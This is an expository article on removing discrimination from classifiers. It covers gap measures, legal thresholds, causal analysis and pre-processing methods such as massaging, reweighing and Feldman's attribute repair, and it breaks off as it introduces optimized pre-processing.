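# Removing discrimination from classifiers by changing the training data or adjusting the model

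## The problem: a classifier, two groups and a bound on the gap between them

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications into "grant" and "refuse" or job applicants into "hire" and "reject". A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from training data, a collection of past cases that records each person's attributes and the outcome that person received. The recorded outcome is the label (Y), and the outcome the classifier assigns is its prediction (Ŷ). Training aims to maximize accuracy, the share of predictions that match the labels.

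Agreement with the labels is a poor goal when the labels come from unfair decisions. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment bureau whose records systematically favour white men for board positions. A model that fits those records well will favour white men too. Another of their cases is harder because the labels are sound. A bank cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with repayments, but family support may correlate with ethnicity, so a risk model that uses ethnicity can be more accurate and more profitable. Lending on that basis is still illegal. The law sometimes requires a less accurate model, as when the European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, although men have more accidents.

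A protected attribute (C) is a group membership, such as sex or ethnicity, on which decisions should not unjustly depend. Deleting this attribute from the data does not always help, since other columns can carry the same information. For example, where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode reveals a good deal about race.

### Measuring the gap

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the problem with ten invented job applicants.

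| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | hired |
| M | Native | University | Board | hired |
| M | Native | High school | Board | hired |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | hired |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | rejected |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | rejected |
| F | Native | High school | Education | rejected |
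| F | Native | None | Healthcare | hired |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | rejected |
| F | Native | High school | Board | hired |

Four of the five men got a job and two of the five women did. Write c+ for the favoured group (men, in this case) and c- for the disadvantaged one. The gap in positive rates is then

P(Y = hired | c+) − P(Y = hired | c-) = 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.40.

For a classifier, the formula is the same with Ŷ in place of Y. Other authors call this quantity the risk difference, the statistical parity difference or "discrimination". Kamiran and Calders defend using the difference because it is the numerator of the usual two-sample t-test and its size is easy to interpret. They concede that similar arguments would support a ratio.

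*Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) uses this measurement to define an engineering task. An engineer is given training data, a classifier and a bound τ, the largest gap the user will accept, and must alter the data, the classifier or both until the gap in predictions is at most τ. The bound applies to the gap in the whole population from which new applicants will come. Nobody observes that population, so the engineer has to estimate the gap from a sample.

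Keeping the gap within the bound is trivial on its own, because a classifier that rejects everyone has a gap of zero. Kamiran and Calders therefore also ask for high accuracy and for about as many positive predictions as there are positive labels in the data, since a bank, for example, can make only a limited number of loans. They also prefer a classifier that does not use the protected attribute when making decisions, because an employer or lender may have to defend that use in court.

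Engineers can intervene before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by relabelling or reweighting some cases. In-processing builds the constraint into the learning algorithm. Most such constraints are not convex, which makes them hard to optimise, so engineers usually substitute an approximation that can add its own bias. Post-processing changes the trained model's decisions without changing the model.

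Dividing the two hiring rates instead of subtracting them gives 0.40/0.80 = 0.50 for the table. Under the four-fifths rule used by American employment regulators, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of a problem. A company can pass this test and fail one based on the gap, or the reverse. If it hires 5% of male applicants and 1% of female applicants, the gap is 0.04, within a bound of 0.05, but the ratio is only 0.20. If it hires 95% and 85%, the gap is 0.10 and the ratio is 0.89. The ratio also depends on whether it compares acceptances or refusals. In the table, women's rejection rate is three times men's (0.60 against 0.20), while the size of the gap is 0.40 either way. Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, report that US courts mainly compare acceptances, whereas the EU's Court of Justice has focused more on the ratio of refusals.

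Equalized odds is a different standard, which Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, summarises as equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label who also get a positive prediction. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label who get a positive prediction. Computing either rate requires predictions, which the table lacks. But a classifier that reproduced all ten labels would have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 for both sexes, so it would satisfy equalized odds and still have a gap of 0.40. The standard counts a prediction as correct when it matches the label, so a classifier can meet it while reproducing any past prejudice recorded in the labels.

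The table also covers only ten people. The textbook 95% interval for a difference between two proportions, which Romei and Ruggieri give, is 0.40 ± 0.55 here, so the data do not even rule out a gap in women's favour. The formula is unreliable for groups this small, but a better one would not establish a gap against women either. With the same hiring rates and 500 people of each sex, the margin would still be about 0.055, wider than a bound of 0.05. Because of this uncertainty, Ferrara objects to the common practice of comparing a single number with a fixed threshold, which raises false alarms about small groups and can miss real disparities in large ones.

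### Where the bound comes from

Zhang and colleagues assume τ = 0.05 in their experiments. A companion paper, *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017), states that Britain's 1975 legislation on sex discrimination sets τ at 0.05, but cites no source. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) makes the same claim in almost the same words.

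The statute does not support this, because sections 1 to 52 of the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* (1975), which contain the definitions, prohibitions and exceptions, include no percentage. Section 1 covers an employer who applies the same condition to everyone when the proportion of women who can comply is "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men. The condition is unlawful if it works to a woman's detriment and the employer cannot justify it on grounds other than sex. The 2010 text of section 1, which the government's legislation website lists as *Sex Discrimination Act 1975 (repealed)* (1975), still uses "considerably smaller".

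The 5% may come from a court ruling or an official guide. Romei and Ruggieri, whose survey Zhang and colleagues cite for the risk difference, write that UK legislation mentions that measure, but they don't give a 5% threshold. Even reading the risk difference into the Act is generous, because "considerably smaller" could equally describe a ratio, and the section compares the shares of people *able to meet a condition*, which need not be the shares who get the job. A bound of 0.05 may be a sensible choice, but the Act does not set it as a legal standard.

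The origin of the American four-fifths figure is better documented. According to *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022), a technical advisory committee of California's Fair Employment Practice Commission introduced it in guidelines on employee selection in October 1972. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978. Their cautious wording, reproduced in *fairmodels* (2021), is that they will "generally" treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact". The software package that *fairmodels* describes uses 0.8 as its default limit for every fairness measure it computes, although the regulation covers only selection rates.

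Lawyers would not use the number this way. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) explains that to show disparate impact (unintentional discrimination through a neutral-looking practice) under American law, a claimant needs a relevant comparison population and a statistically significant difference. The employer can then offer justifications, so a single ratio is at most an early step. In a 2024 version of the paper, Watkins and Chen argue that the field has created new potential for ethical harm by turning one part of the law into a general metric. American law also has other tests, and they can conflict. Romei and Ruggieri describe the Castaneda rule, from a 1977 case about jury selection, under which the number of people chosen from a protected group should not fall three or more standard deviations below what random selection would produce. The ten applicants in the table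 fail the four-fifths rule badly but easily pass the Castaneda rule. Random selection would put three women among the six people hired, and the actual number is two, which is only 0.8 standard deviations short.

European Union law sets no standard number to use for τ. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) describes the threshold for illegal disparity as a contextual and political question that national courts and the European Court of Justice have traditionally answered. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) accordingly uses a different τ for each scenario in its experiments. It also suggests writing a margin into the EU's AI Act, then a draft. A plaintiff would have to prove discrimination if the developer stayed within the margin, and a court would presume it otherwise. Without such a rule, an engineer or a regulator has to choose τ, or it is negotiated,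 as it was for Meta's housing advertisements.

### When the gap is a causal effect

The ten applicants applied for three types of job. All four who applied for board posts, three men and one woman, got one. In healthcare, one of two men succeeded and so did the only woman. The employer rejected the other three applicants, all women who had applied for jobs in education. Within each type of job, women did no worse than men, yet the overall gap is 0.40.

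Real data can look like this too. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of its male applicants and 34% of its female applicants, but within departments the rates for men and women were roughly equal (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*). Whether such a gap is unjust depends on how it arose, which can't be determined from the gap alone.

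Researchers write down their assumptions about how a gap arose in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In the loan example that Zhang and colleagues use in *A Causal Framework*, race has an arrow to the loan decision, and it also influences the decision through postcode and through income. An intervention, written do(C = c+), means setting C to c+ for everyone while every other mechanism in the graph goes on working as before. The total causal effect of group membership is

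P(Y = positive | do(c+)) − P(Y = positive | do(c-)).

This is a thought experiment. No one can reassign people's race and rerun a bank's decisions, so the effect has to be estimated from ordinary records. This requires assuming that there are no hidden common causes, meaning unrecorded factors that influence two or more of the attributes in the graph.

Given that assumption, Zhang and colleagues prove that the raw gap equals the total causal effect whenever nothing in the graph causes C. The proof is short. Without hidden common causes, the probability of any combination of attributes is a product with one factor for each attribute, namely the probability of its value given its direct causes:

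P(c, z, y) = P(c | causes of C) × P(z | causes of Z) × P(y | causes of Y),

where Z stands for all the other attributes, each with a factor of its own. To compute the result of do(c+), one strikes out the factor for C, puts c+ wherever C occurs in the remaining factors, and sums over the values of Z. To compute the ordinary rate among members of c+, one keeps every factor, sums, and divides by P(c+). If C has no causes in the graph, its factor is just P(c+). It is the same in every term of the sum, the division cancels it, and the two calculations give the same answer. If age influenced C, the factor would be P(c+ | age), which changes from term to term and does not cancel.

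Zhang and colleagues consider the condition reasonable because a protected attribute is "always an inherent nature of an individual". That is plausible for sex or race but less so for marital status, which the 1975 Act also protects, because age affects both whether people are married and what they earn. Makhlouf and colleagues give a numerical example of the same problem, in which an invented system for firing teachers is suspected of penalising those who start the year with weak classes. The raw firing rate is 0.058 for both weak and strong classes, but the school's neighbourhood influences both the level of the class and the decision to fire. When Makhlouf and colleagues intervene on the level of the class, the firing rate is 0.13 for weak classes and about 0.044 for strong ones.

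Even where the equality holds, it doesn't isolate the employer's prejudice, because the total effect covers every route from group membership to outcome. If sex influences which jobs people apply for, and the type of job influences who gets hired, the 0.40 includes that route as well as any prejudice on the employer's part. Zhang and colleagues count all of it as discrimination because they consider the total effect the easiest to interpret and estimate. Anyone who thinks some routes are legitimate has to measure effects along chosen routes instead.

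The proof also requires the records to be a fair sample of the population, and selection can break the equality even when nothing causes C. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and half of each group are skilled. A first screening passes every man but only the skilled women. A panel then rejects the unskilled men and hires 40 of the 50 skilled men and 30 of the 50 skilled women. Among all applicants, the hiring rates are 0.40 for men and 0.30 for women, so being male raises the chance of a job by 0.10. But the panel's records include only the 100 men and 50 women who passed the screening, so the rates there are 0.40 for men and 0.60 for women, a gap of 0.20 in favour of women. Closing the gap in those records would take jobs away from women, even though they are hired at a lower rate than men among all applicants.

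## Changing labels, weights or samples: the methods of Kamiran and Calders

The obvious way to keep a classifier from favouring men is to delete the column for sex before training. Kamiran and Calders tried this kind of deletion on four datasets. On each, they trained a decision tree, which classifies people by a series of tests on their attributes, once with the protected attribute and once without it.

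| Training data | Gap in predictions before deletion | Change in percentage points | Gap after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census of 2001 | 34.91% | −16.99 | 17.92% |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14% | −2.07 | 38.07% |
| German credit | 11.09% | −1.77 | 9.32% |
| Census Income | 16.48% | +0.17 | 16.65% |

The Census Income data, often called Adult, record whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000 a year. Deleting sex from these data made the gap slightly larger. The other columns include marital status and household role, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a tree can still infer most people's sex. In the Dutch data, where the task is to predict who has a prestigious occupation, deleting sex halved the gap. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, observe that many attributes in the Dutch data are only weakly related to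 sex, which would explain the difference.

An engineer could then also delete the columns that correlate most with sex. This narrows the gap further but also lowers accuracy, because those columns often contain legitimate information too. For example, a postcode reflects property prices.

Kamiran and Calders instead keep the columns and remove the correlation between group and outcome in the training data. The engineer needs the protected attribute to edit the data, but the finished classifier can make decisions without it.

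### Relabelling

In "massaging", the engineer changes some negative labels in c- to positive and the same number of positive labels in c+ to negative, so the total number of positive labels stays the same.

To decide whose labels to change, the engineer first uses the original data to train a ranker, a model that scores each person's chance of a positive outcome. For the ten job applicants from the previous section, Kamiran and Calders used naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each attribute as a separate piece of evidence. The three rejected women scored 40%, 2% and 2%, and the four hired men scored 69%, 89%, 98% and 98%. Massaging promotes the rejected woman with the highest score, a native high-school graduate who applied for a job in education, and demotes the hired man with the lowest score, a non-native high-school graduate who applied in healthcare. Three of the five men and three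 of the five women are now labeled "hired", so the gap is zero.

One reason to start with borderline cases is that changing them does the least damage to accuracy, since the ranker's predictions for them are the least certain. Another is that prejudice most plausibly decided their outcomes. Žliobaitė and colleagues model this second reason with a decision-maker who scores each candidate fairly, adds a fixed bonus for men and subtracts the same amount for women, and then accepts everyone above a threshold. The bias then changes the outcome only for people whose fair score was close to the threshold.

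The number of changes follows from simple arithmetic. Let n₋ and n₊ be the numbers of people in c- and c+, and n the total. Each relabelled pair raises the positive rate in c- by 1/n₋ and lowers the rate in c+ by 1/n₊, so it reduces the gap by

1/n₋ + 1/n₊ = n / (n₋ × n₊).

Closing the gap completely therefore takes

M = gap × n₋ × n₊ / n

pairs, rounded up. For the ten applicants, M = 0.40 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1.

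Kamiran and Calders always aim for a gap of zero. If the user accepts a bound τ, the engineer has to remove only the excess, and the number of pairs to change becomes M = (gap − τ) × n₋ × n₊ / n. The Census Income data contain 16,192 women and 32,650 men, with a gap of 19.45% in the labels. Removing the whole gap takes about 2,106 pairs. Meeting a bound of 5% takes about 1,565 pairs, which still means changing about 3,130 labels, or 6.4% of the records.

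Researchers are still developing relabelling methods. *GFLC* (2025) scores each possible label change partly by its effect on the ratio between the groups' positive rates. Among the ten applicants, changing one woman's label to positive while leaving the men's labels unchanged would raise this ratio from 0.50 to 0.75.

### Weights and samples

After massaging, the data contain outcomes that never happened. Kamiran and Calders call this "rather intrusive" and offer reweighing as an alternative that leaves every label alone. Each person receives the weight

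W = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome).

Each person's weight is the share of people who would have their combination of group and outcome if the two were independent, divided by the share who actually have it. Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of the applicants got a job, so 30% would be hired women if sex and hiring were independent. The actual share is 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5.

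| Group and outcome | Actual number | Number under independence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Men, hired | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With these weights, each sex has a weighted total of three hired and two rejected. During training, an error on the one rejected man counts as two errors. Reweighing requires no ranker or guess about which individuals suffered from prejudice, because everyone with the same group and outcome gets the same weight.

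An engineer can also build a bound into the weights, although Kamiran and Calders do not. If p is the overall positive rate, the engineer can aim for a rate of p + τ × n₋/n in c+ and p − τ × n₊/n in c-. These targets differ by τ and leave the overall rate unchanged. With τ = 0.05, the targets are 0.625 for the men and 0.575 for the women, and the weight of a hired woman falls from 1.5 to 0.575/0.40, or about 1.44.

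Reweighing has become a standard tool, and Amsterdam later tried it in a welfare model. The open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 includes reweighing. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, notes that the toolkit's version works with any model that can use weights.

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders use the weights to set how many people to draw from each group. The new training set should contain three hired women, two rejected women, three hired men and two rejected men. Uniform sampling draws the required number at random from each of these four groups, with replacement, so the same person can appear more than once.

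Preferential sampling also uses a ranker, and it duplicates or removes only borderline cases. Among the ten applicants, it would duplicate the hired woman with the lower score (76%) and the only rejected man (30%). It would remove the rejected woman who scored 40% and the hired man who scored 69%, the same two people whom massaging would relabel. In larger datasets, the method moves each person to the bottom of the list after duplicating them, so that the next copy comes from someone else.

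### What a smaller gap costs

Kamiran and Calders also calculated the smallest loss of accuracy needed to reduce the gap by a given amount. They began with an imaginary perfect classifier, which reproduces every label. Any change to its predictions is an error, so they looked for the fewest changes that would reduce the gap by that amount.

If the number of positive predictions is free to vary, the cheapest course is to change predictions only in the smaller group, because each person there makes up a larger share of the group. The loss is

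loss in accuracy = (size of the smaller group / n) × reduction in the gap.

Women make up 33% of the census data, so each percentage point removed from the gap lowers accuracy by 0.33 points. Removing the whole 19.45-point gap lowers accuracy by about 6.4 points.

A bank with a fixed number of loans can't just approve more women. Each extra approval for a woman means one fewer for a man, which is the same exchange as in massaging, and each pair adds two errors. The loss becomes

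loss in accuracy = 2 × (n₋/n) × (n₊/n) × reduction in the gap,

or about 8.6 points on the census data. For a bound of 0.05 the two losses are about 4.8 and 6.4 points. Both formulas are linear, so the last point of the gap costs as much to remove as the first.

Reversing predictions loses less accuracy when the classifier makes mistakes, because some reversals correct them. If a classifier has accuracy a, reversing a random prediction within a group makes a correct prediction wrong with probability a and a wrong one right with probability 1 − a, so the expected loss per reversal is 2a − 1. Both formulas need this extra factor, which is 0.72 at an accuracy of 86%, and the loss of accuracy is still linear.

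Scores make it possible to do better than reversing predictions at random. If a model gives someone a 55% chance of a positive outcome and the score is reliable, reversing the prediction loses only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 correct predictions on average. For someone with a score of 95%, the loss is 0.90. Starting with the least certain cases therefore reduces discrimination with little loss of accuracy at first, but each reversal loses more as those cases run out. Kamiran and Calders measured this trade-off on the census data for three types of classifier, though they did not derive it theoretically. In each case, choosing by score gave a considerably better trade-off than choosing at random.

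These ideal classifiers treat men and women differently when making decisions, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid. They therefore use the results as an upper limit on what their pre-processing methods can achieve.

### How the methods performed

Kamiran and Calders tested the methods with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They edited only the training parts, so accuracy means agreement with the original labels, including any that came from prejudice. They accept that this is debatable, but any other measure would have required them to assume which labels were wrong.

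Preferential sampling with a decision tree cut the gap on the census data from 16.48% to 3.32% and lowered accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. The tree could use sex when making predictions in this test, but Kamiran and Calders report very similar results when it could not. By the formulas above, random reversals achieving the same reduction would have lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 4.2 points, compared with 1.75 here. Still, the 1.75-point loss is nearly a fifth of the tree's advantage over predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right about 76% of the time.

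A gap of 3.32% is within a bound of 0.05, or 5%, but the edited training data had a gap of zero. How much of the reduction carries over to a classifier's predictions depends on the type of classifier. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each person the majority label of the seven most similar people in the training data, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 17.93% to 0.11%.

Kamiran and Calders massaged the data and varied the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19. Both the remaining gap and the accuracy rose with the number of neighbours. A classifier that uses a single neighbour is sensitive to every changed label, but when it uses nineteen, the other labels often outweigh a changed one. Kamiran and Calders advise choosing an unstable classifier (one that reacts strongly to small changes in the data) if a small gap matters most, and a stable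 one if accuracy does.

Across the census experiments, massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of accuracy and gap. Reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat worse, but almost all the combinations were better than those from deleting columns.

A newer test is less favourable to reweighing. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on eleven datasets. They compared equal weights, weights from Kamiran and Calders's formula, and weights from a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly recombining and altering its best candidates. Each approach produced 1,000 models per run, and they judged each set of models by the range and quality of its trade-offs. The formula did not do significantly better than equal weights. When the goals were accuracy and a small gap,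 the genetic algorithm beat the formula on ten of the eleven datasets.

This way of scoring favours the genetic algorithm because it rewards variety, and the algorithm tries many sets of weights while the formula gives a single set aimed at a gap of zero. Comparing the formula with equal weights avoids that problem, since neither approach varies its weights. In that comparison, the estimate favoured the formula but was too uncertain to rule out no difference. An engineer with enough computing power to train a model repeatedly has good reason to treat the formula's weights as a starting point for a search.

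### Is the whole gap discrimination?

All these methods aim for equal positive rates across groups. They assume that without discrimination, group membership would have no causal effect on the outcome, direct or indirect. If the groups differ in ways that should affect the outcome, the methods replace correct labels or proportions with wrong ones.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the harm from reweighing in simulated medical data with accurate labels. A positive prediction flags a patient as having a condition, so the main harm is a missed case. In one set-up, 13.5% of a minority group had the condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. The minority made up 20% of the population. With a logistic regression, a standard model for estimating probabilities, reweighing roughly halved the gap in positive predictions between the groups. But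 it also made the model miss 36.8% of the minority's cases instead of 30.7%, or about 82 more per 10,000 members of the group.

The difference between the groups' miss rates shrank, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from a rise in the minority's miss rate. An engineer who checked only overall accuracy and the gaps would not have noticed this rise, because accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points and the smaller gap would look like progress towards equalized odds. With a decision tree, the miss rates were almost equal before reweighing and differed by 4.3 points afterwards.

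The minority bears most of the cost because of how the weights work. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighing moves each group's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by

log-odds of the overall rate − log-odds of the group's own rate.

The overall rate is an average weighted by group size, so it lies closer to the majority's rate than to the minority's. In the simulations, the higher group's rate fell by 0.26 when that group was the minority and by only 0.07 when it was the majority.

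The conclusion can reverse if the labels are wrong. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, for which American women from ethnic minorities are less likely to get screening or treatment. Their cases may be missing from the records, which would make the recorded rate too low. Reweighing would raise the model's estimate of their risk, which could correct the error. But the weights depend only on the recorded rates, so they would be the same whether the group was under-recorded or healthier.

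Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, tested massaging on data for which they knew the unbiased labels. When they created a gap between groups that was partly genuine and partly due to biased labelling, massaging pushed the whole gap towards zero. They also used records of 856 students, which contained actual exam results and guesses about who would pass, made by annotators whom researchers had primed against boys. A model that explicitly described the annotators' bias predicted the actual results better than massaging did, but massaging and the other standard methods appeared better when measured against the biased guesses. To use the explicit model, someone must know how often the bias changes a label, or estimate this from a sample that has both biased and unbiased labels.

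### Separating explained from unexplained gaps

Kamiran and Calders concede in their conclusion that requiring a gap of zero is often too strict. If more men than women have had several car accidents, an insurer may reasonably turn down more men. Žliobaitė and colleagues based a new method on this objection. They illustrate it with an invented university that favours men in both its programmes.

| Programme | Women: applicants and admission rate | Men: applicants and admission rate | Corrected rate |
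|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800, 15% | 200, 25% | 20% |
| Computer science | 200, 35% | 800, 45% | 40% |

Overall the university admits 41% of men and 19% of women, a gap of 22 points. Part of it arises because women mostly apply to medicine, which is harder to enter. To find out how much, Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate the rate at which each programme would have admitted everyone in the absence of bias. They use the simple average of the men's and women's rates, on the assumption that the bias helped men about as much as it hurt women. The explainable part of the gap is then

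Σ [P(e | c+) − P(e | c-)] × corrected rate for e,

where e runs over the programmes. At the corrected rates the university would have admitted 36% of men and 24% of women. So 12 points of the gap are explainable and the other 10 are what Žliobaitė and colleagues call "bad" discrimination.

The choice of average affects how much of the difference counts as explainable. The actual admission rate for all applicants is 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. Using these rates would make medicine look more selective than it is, because most of its applicants are women who faced a biased decision. The explainable part would grow to 15.6 points, and a classifier could still penalise women through their choice of programme.

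Local massaging applies the earlier method within each programme until men and women both reach the corrected rate. It promotes 40 women and demotes 10 men in medicine, and promotes 10 women and demotes 40 men in computer science. Ordinary, global massaging would relabel 110 pairs instead of 50 and would go past the point where men and women have equal chances within each programme.

Local preferential sampling duplicates and removes borderline cases within each programme. The published pseudocode seems to contain a slip, because it duplicates and removes only half as many people as local massaging relabels. This would raise women's rate in medicine to 17.5% instead of 20%.

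Suppose the type of job counts as a legitimate explanation for the gap among the ten job applicants. No men applied for jobs in education, so there is no average to take there, but we can use the women's rate of zero. The explainable part is then 0.55, which exceeds the whole gap of 0.40. The remainder of −0.15 points to a bias against men, although it rests on a single rejected man in healthcare. Global massaging would have made this bias worse, because it took a healthcare job from the other man and gave a woman a job in education.

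Žliobaitė and colleagues tested both versions on the census data, using each attribute in turn as the explanation. When they treated marital status, age or weekly working hours as legitimate, the global methods overcorrected and left men at a disadvantage. The local methods brought the unexplained gap close to zero for nearly every attribute, and accuracy fell by 5% at most. They worked less well on the Dutch data. The local methods also worked well when the researchers combined several explanations by clustering similar people.

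Žliobaitė and colleagues leave it to the law or to experts to decide which explanations are legitimate. Household role, for example, explains much of the gap in the census data, but "husband" and "wife" largely restate a person's sex. They also assume that past discrimination was based directly on sex. If a university had made medicine harder to enter because women wanted to study it, their formula would count the resulting difference in admissions as explained.

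Checking a single explanation can also miss discrimination altogether. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* gives an example in which men and women have practically equal admission rates, both overall and within each subject. But among computer science applicants with low test scores, the university admits 30% of women and 36% of men, and among those with high scores it admits 50% of women and 40% of men. These differences cancel out, so a local method that looked only at the subject would find nothing to repair.

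In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested the local methods more strictly on real data. They used a causal graph to choose the attributes that define comparable people, then looked for gaps of 0.05 or more in each resulting subgroup. Before any repair, 139 of 376 subgroups in the census data and all 12 in the Dutch data had such a gap. Local massaging, applied to one attribute after another, reduced these counts to 97 and 4, and local preferential sampling reduced them to 108 and 8. One reason gaps remained is that a repair for one attribute can disturb an earlier repair for another. Some of the remaining gaps are probably noise, since many of the 376 census subgroups must be small. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Dutch gaps, because some 60,000 records are divided among only 12 subgroups.

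## Rewriting the attributes: disparate impact removal and optimized pre-processing

Relabelling and reweighing don't change the other columns, so household role still reveals sex in the edited census data. An engineer can instead change those columns until they no longer reveal sex. A classifier whose inputs carry no information about sex will accept men and women at the same rate, even if its training labels came from prejudiced decisions.

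### Testing whether the attributes reveal the group

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, begin with a test. They train a model to guess each person's group from the other attributes and measure its balanced error rate (BER), which is the average of the error rates in the two groups:

BER = [P(guess c- | c+) + P(guess c+ | c-)] / 2.

Guessing at random gives a BER of 0.5. So does guessing "man" for everyone in the census data, although that guess is right 67% of the time. For the ten job applicants, a simple rule is to guess "woman" for anyone who applied for a job in education and "man" for everyone else. This rule is right about all five men and wrong about two of the five women, so its BER is (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2.

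The BER matters because any hiring rule can double as a guess about sex: guess "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected. This guess is wrong about the rejected men and the hired women, so

BER = (1 − men's hiring rate + women's hiring rate) / 2 = (1 − gap) / 2.

Feldman and colleagues use this to turn the four-fifths rule into a threshold. Suppose an employer hires a share β of the women and breaks the rule. Then the men's hiring rate is at least β/0.8, or 1.25β, so the gap is at least 0.25β and the BER is at most 1/2 − β/8. If nobody can guess sex from the attributes with a BER that low, no classifier that uses only those attributes and hires a share β of the women can break the rule. For the ten applicants, β is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.45. The guess based on job type has a BER of 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the data fail the test.

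An auditor can run this test without access to the employer's algorithm. But β depends on a classifier that may not exist yet, and Feldman and colleagues estimate it from the data. If the classifier is more selective than estimated, the certificate no longer applies. Suppose the best possible guess has a BER of 0.48. The data pass at β = 0.4, but they may allow a classifier that hires 5% of men and 1% of women, for a ratio of only 0.20. A bound on the gap between hiring rates avoids this problem. By the formula above, a gap larger than τ requires a BER below (1 − τ)/2, which is 0.475 for τ = 0.05, whatever the hiring rates.

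Either certificate also assumes that the engineer has found the best possible guess. Feldman and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard classifier, adapted to minimize the BER. A better model might find a pattern that this one missed. In their experiments, a few datasets passed the test and still produced classifiers that violated the four-fifths rule, though all of these were close to the threshold.

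### Moving both groups towards the same values

If the data fail, the engineer can repair each numerical attribute separately. Feldman and colleagues rank people within their own group and replace each value with the median of the groups' values at that rank. For two groups, this is the midpoint. A partial repair moves each value only a fraction λ of the way:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × common value at that rank.

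Here are invented test scores for five men and five women.

| Rank within own sex | Men, original | Women, original | Men, λ = 0.5 | Women, λ = 0.5 | Both, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 82 | 88 | 84 | 86 |
| 2 | 80 | 68 | 77 | 71 | 74 |
| 3 | 72 | 52 | 67 | 57 | 62 |
| 4 | 64 | 48 | 60 | 52 | 56 |
| 5 | 50 | 42 | 48 | 44 | 46 |

After a full repair, men and women have the same five scores, so any cut-off accepts as many women as men. The repair keeps the ranking within each sex, so the scores remain useful for prediction. Feldman and colleagues do not change the labels.

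A partial repair is harder to interpret. Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores at least 60. On the original scores, four men and two women qualify, a gap of 0.40. At λ = 0.5 the same people qualify, so the gap is unchanged. With a cut-off of 70, three men and one woman qualify on the original scores, which is also a gap of 0.40, but at λ = 0.5 two men and two women qualify and the gap is zero. The effect of λ therefore depends on the classifier's cut-off, which is unknown before training. An engineer who needs a gap of at most 0.05 has to try several values of λ and measure the gap each time. For a version of partial repair that moves people by rank instead of by value, Feldman and colleagues conjecture that fairness changes steadily in one direction as λ rises. They don't prove it, and even with a proof the engineer would still have to find out which λ gives which gap.

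Even λ = 1 guarantees a gap of zero only when the classifier uses a single attribute. Suppose applicants take two tests, and half the men and half the women pass each one. The men who pass one test also pass the other, while every woman passes exactly one. Each test has the same pass rate for both sexes, so the repair changes nothing. An employer who requires both passes will hire half the men and no women. Experiments on new data, described in later sections, confirm that gaps can remain after attribute repair.

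The engineer must also repair every new applicant's score, because the classifier was trained on repaired ones. A man with 72 and a woman with 52 both have their scores changed to 62, so the employer needs to know each applicant's sex and adjusts the score because of it. American law may treat that as intentional discrimination. Feldman and colleagues point to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a city discriminated against the majority by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial impact. They also note that the University of Texas avoided using race directly by ranking students within their high schools and admitting the top tenth of every class.

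Feldman and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy as the change in balanced accuracy, 1 − BER, this time for predicting the labels. On the census data, a full repair for sex lowered it from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, where the groups were people under and over 25, it fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance. The census result probably understates the loss. The repair needs values that have an order, so Feldman and colleagues first deleted every column without one, including marital status and occupation. The two-point loss doesn't include whatever accuracy those columns would have added.

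### Choosing the changes by optimization

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, change attributes and labels together and let an optimization program decide how. The result is a table of probabilities. For each type of record, meaning a combination of group (C), other attributes (Z) and label (Y), it gives the chance of turning the record into each possible new combination (Z′, Y′). Group membership stays the same. The program solves this problem:

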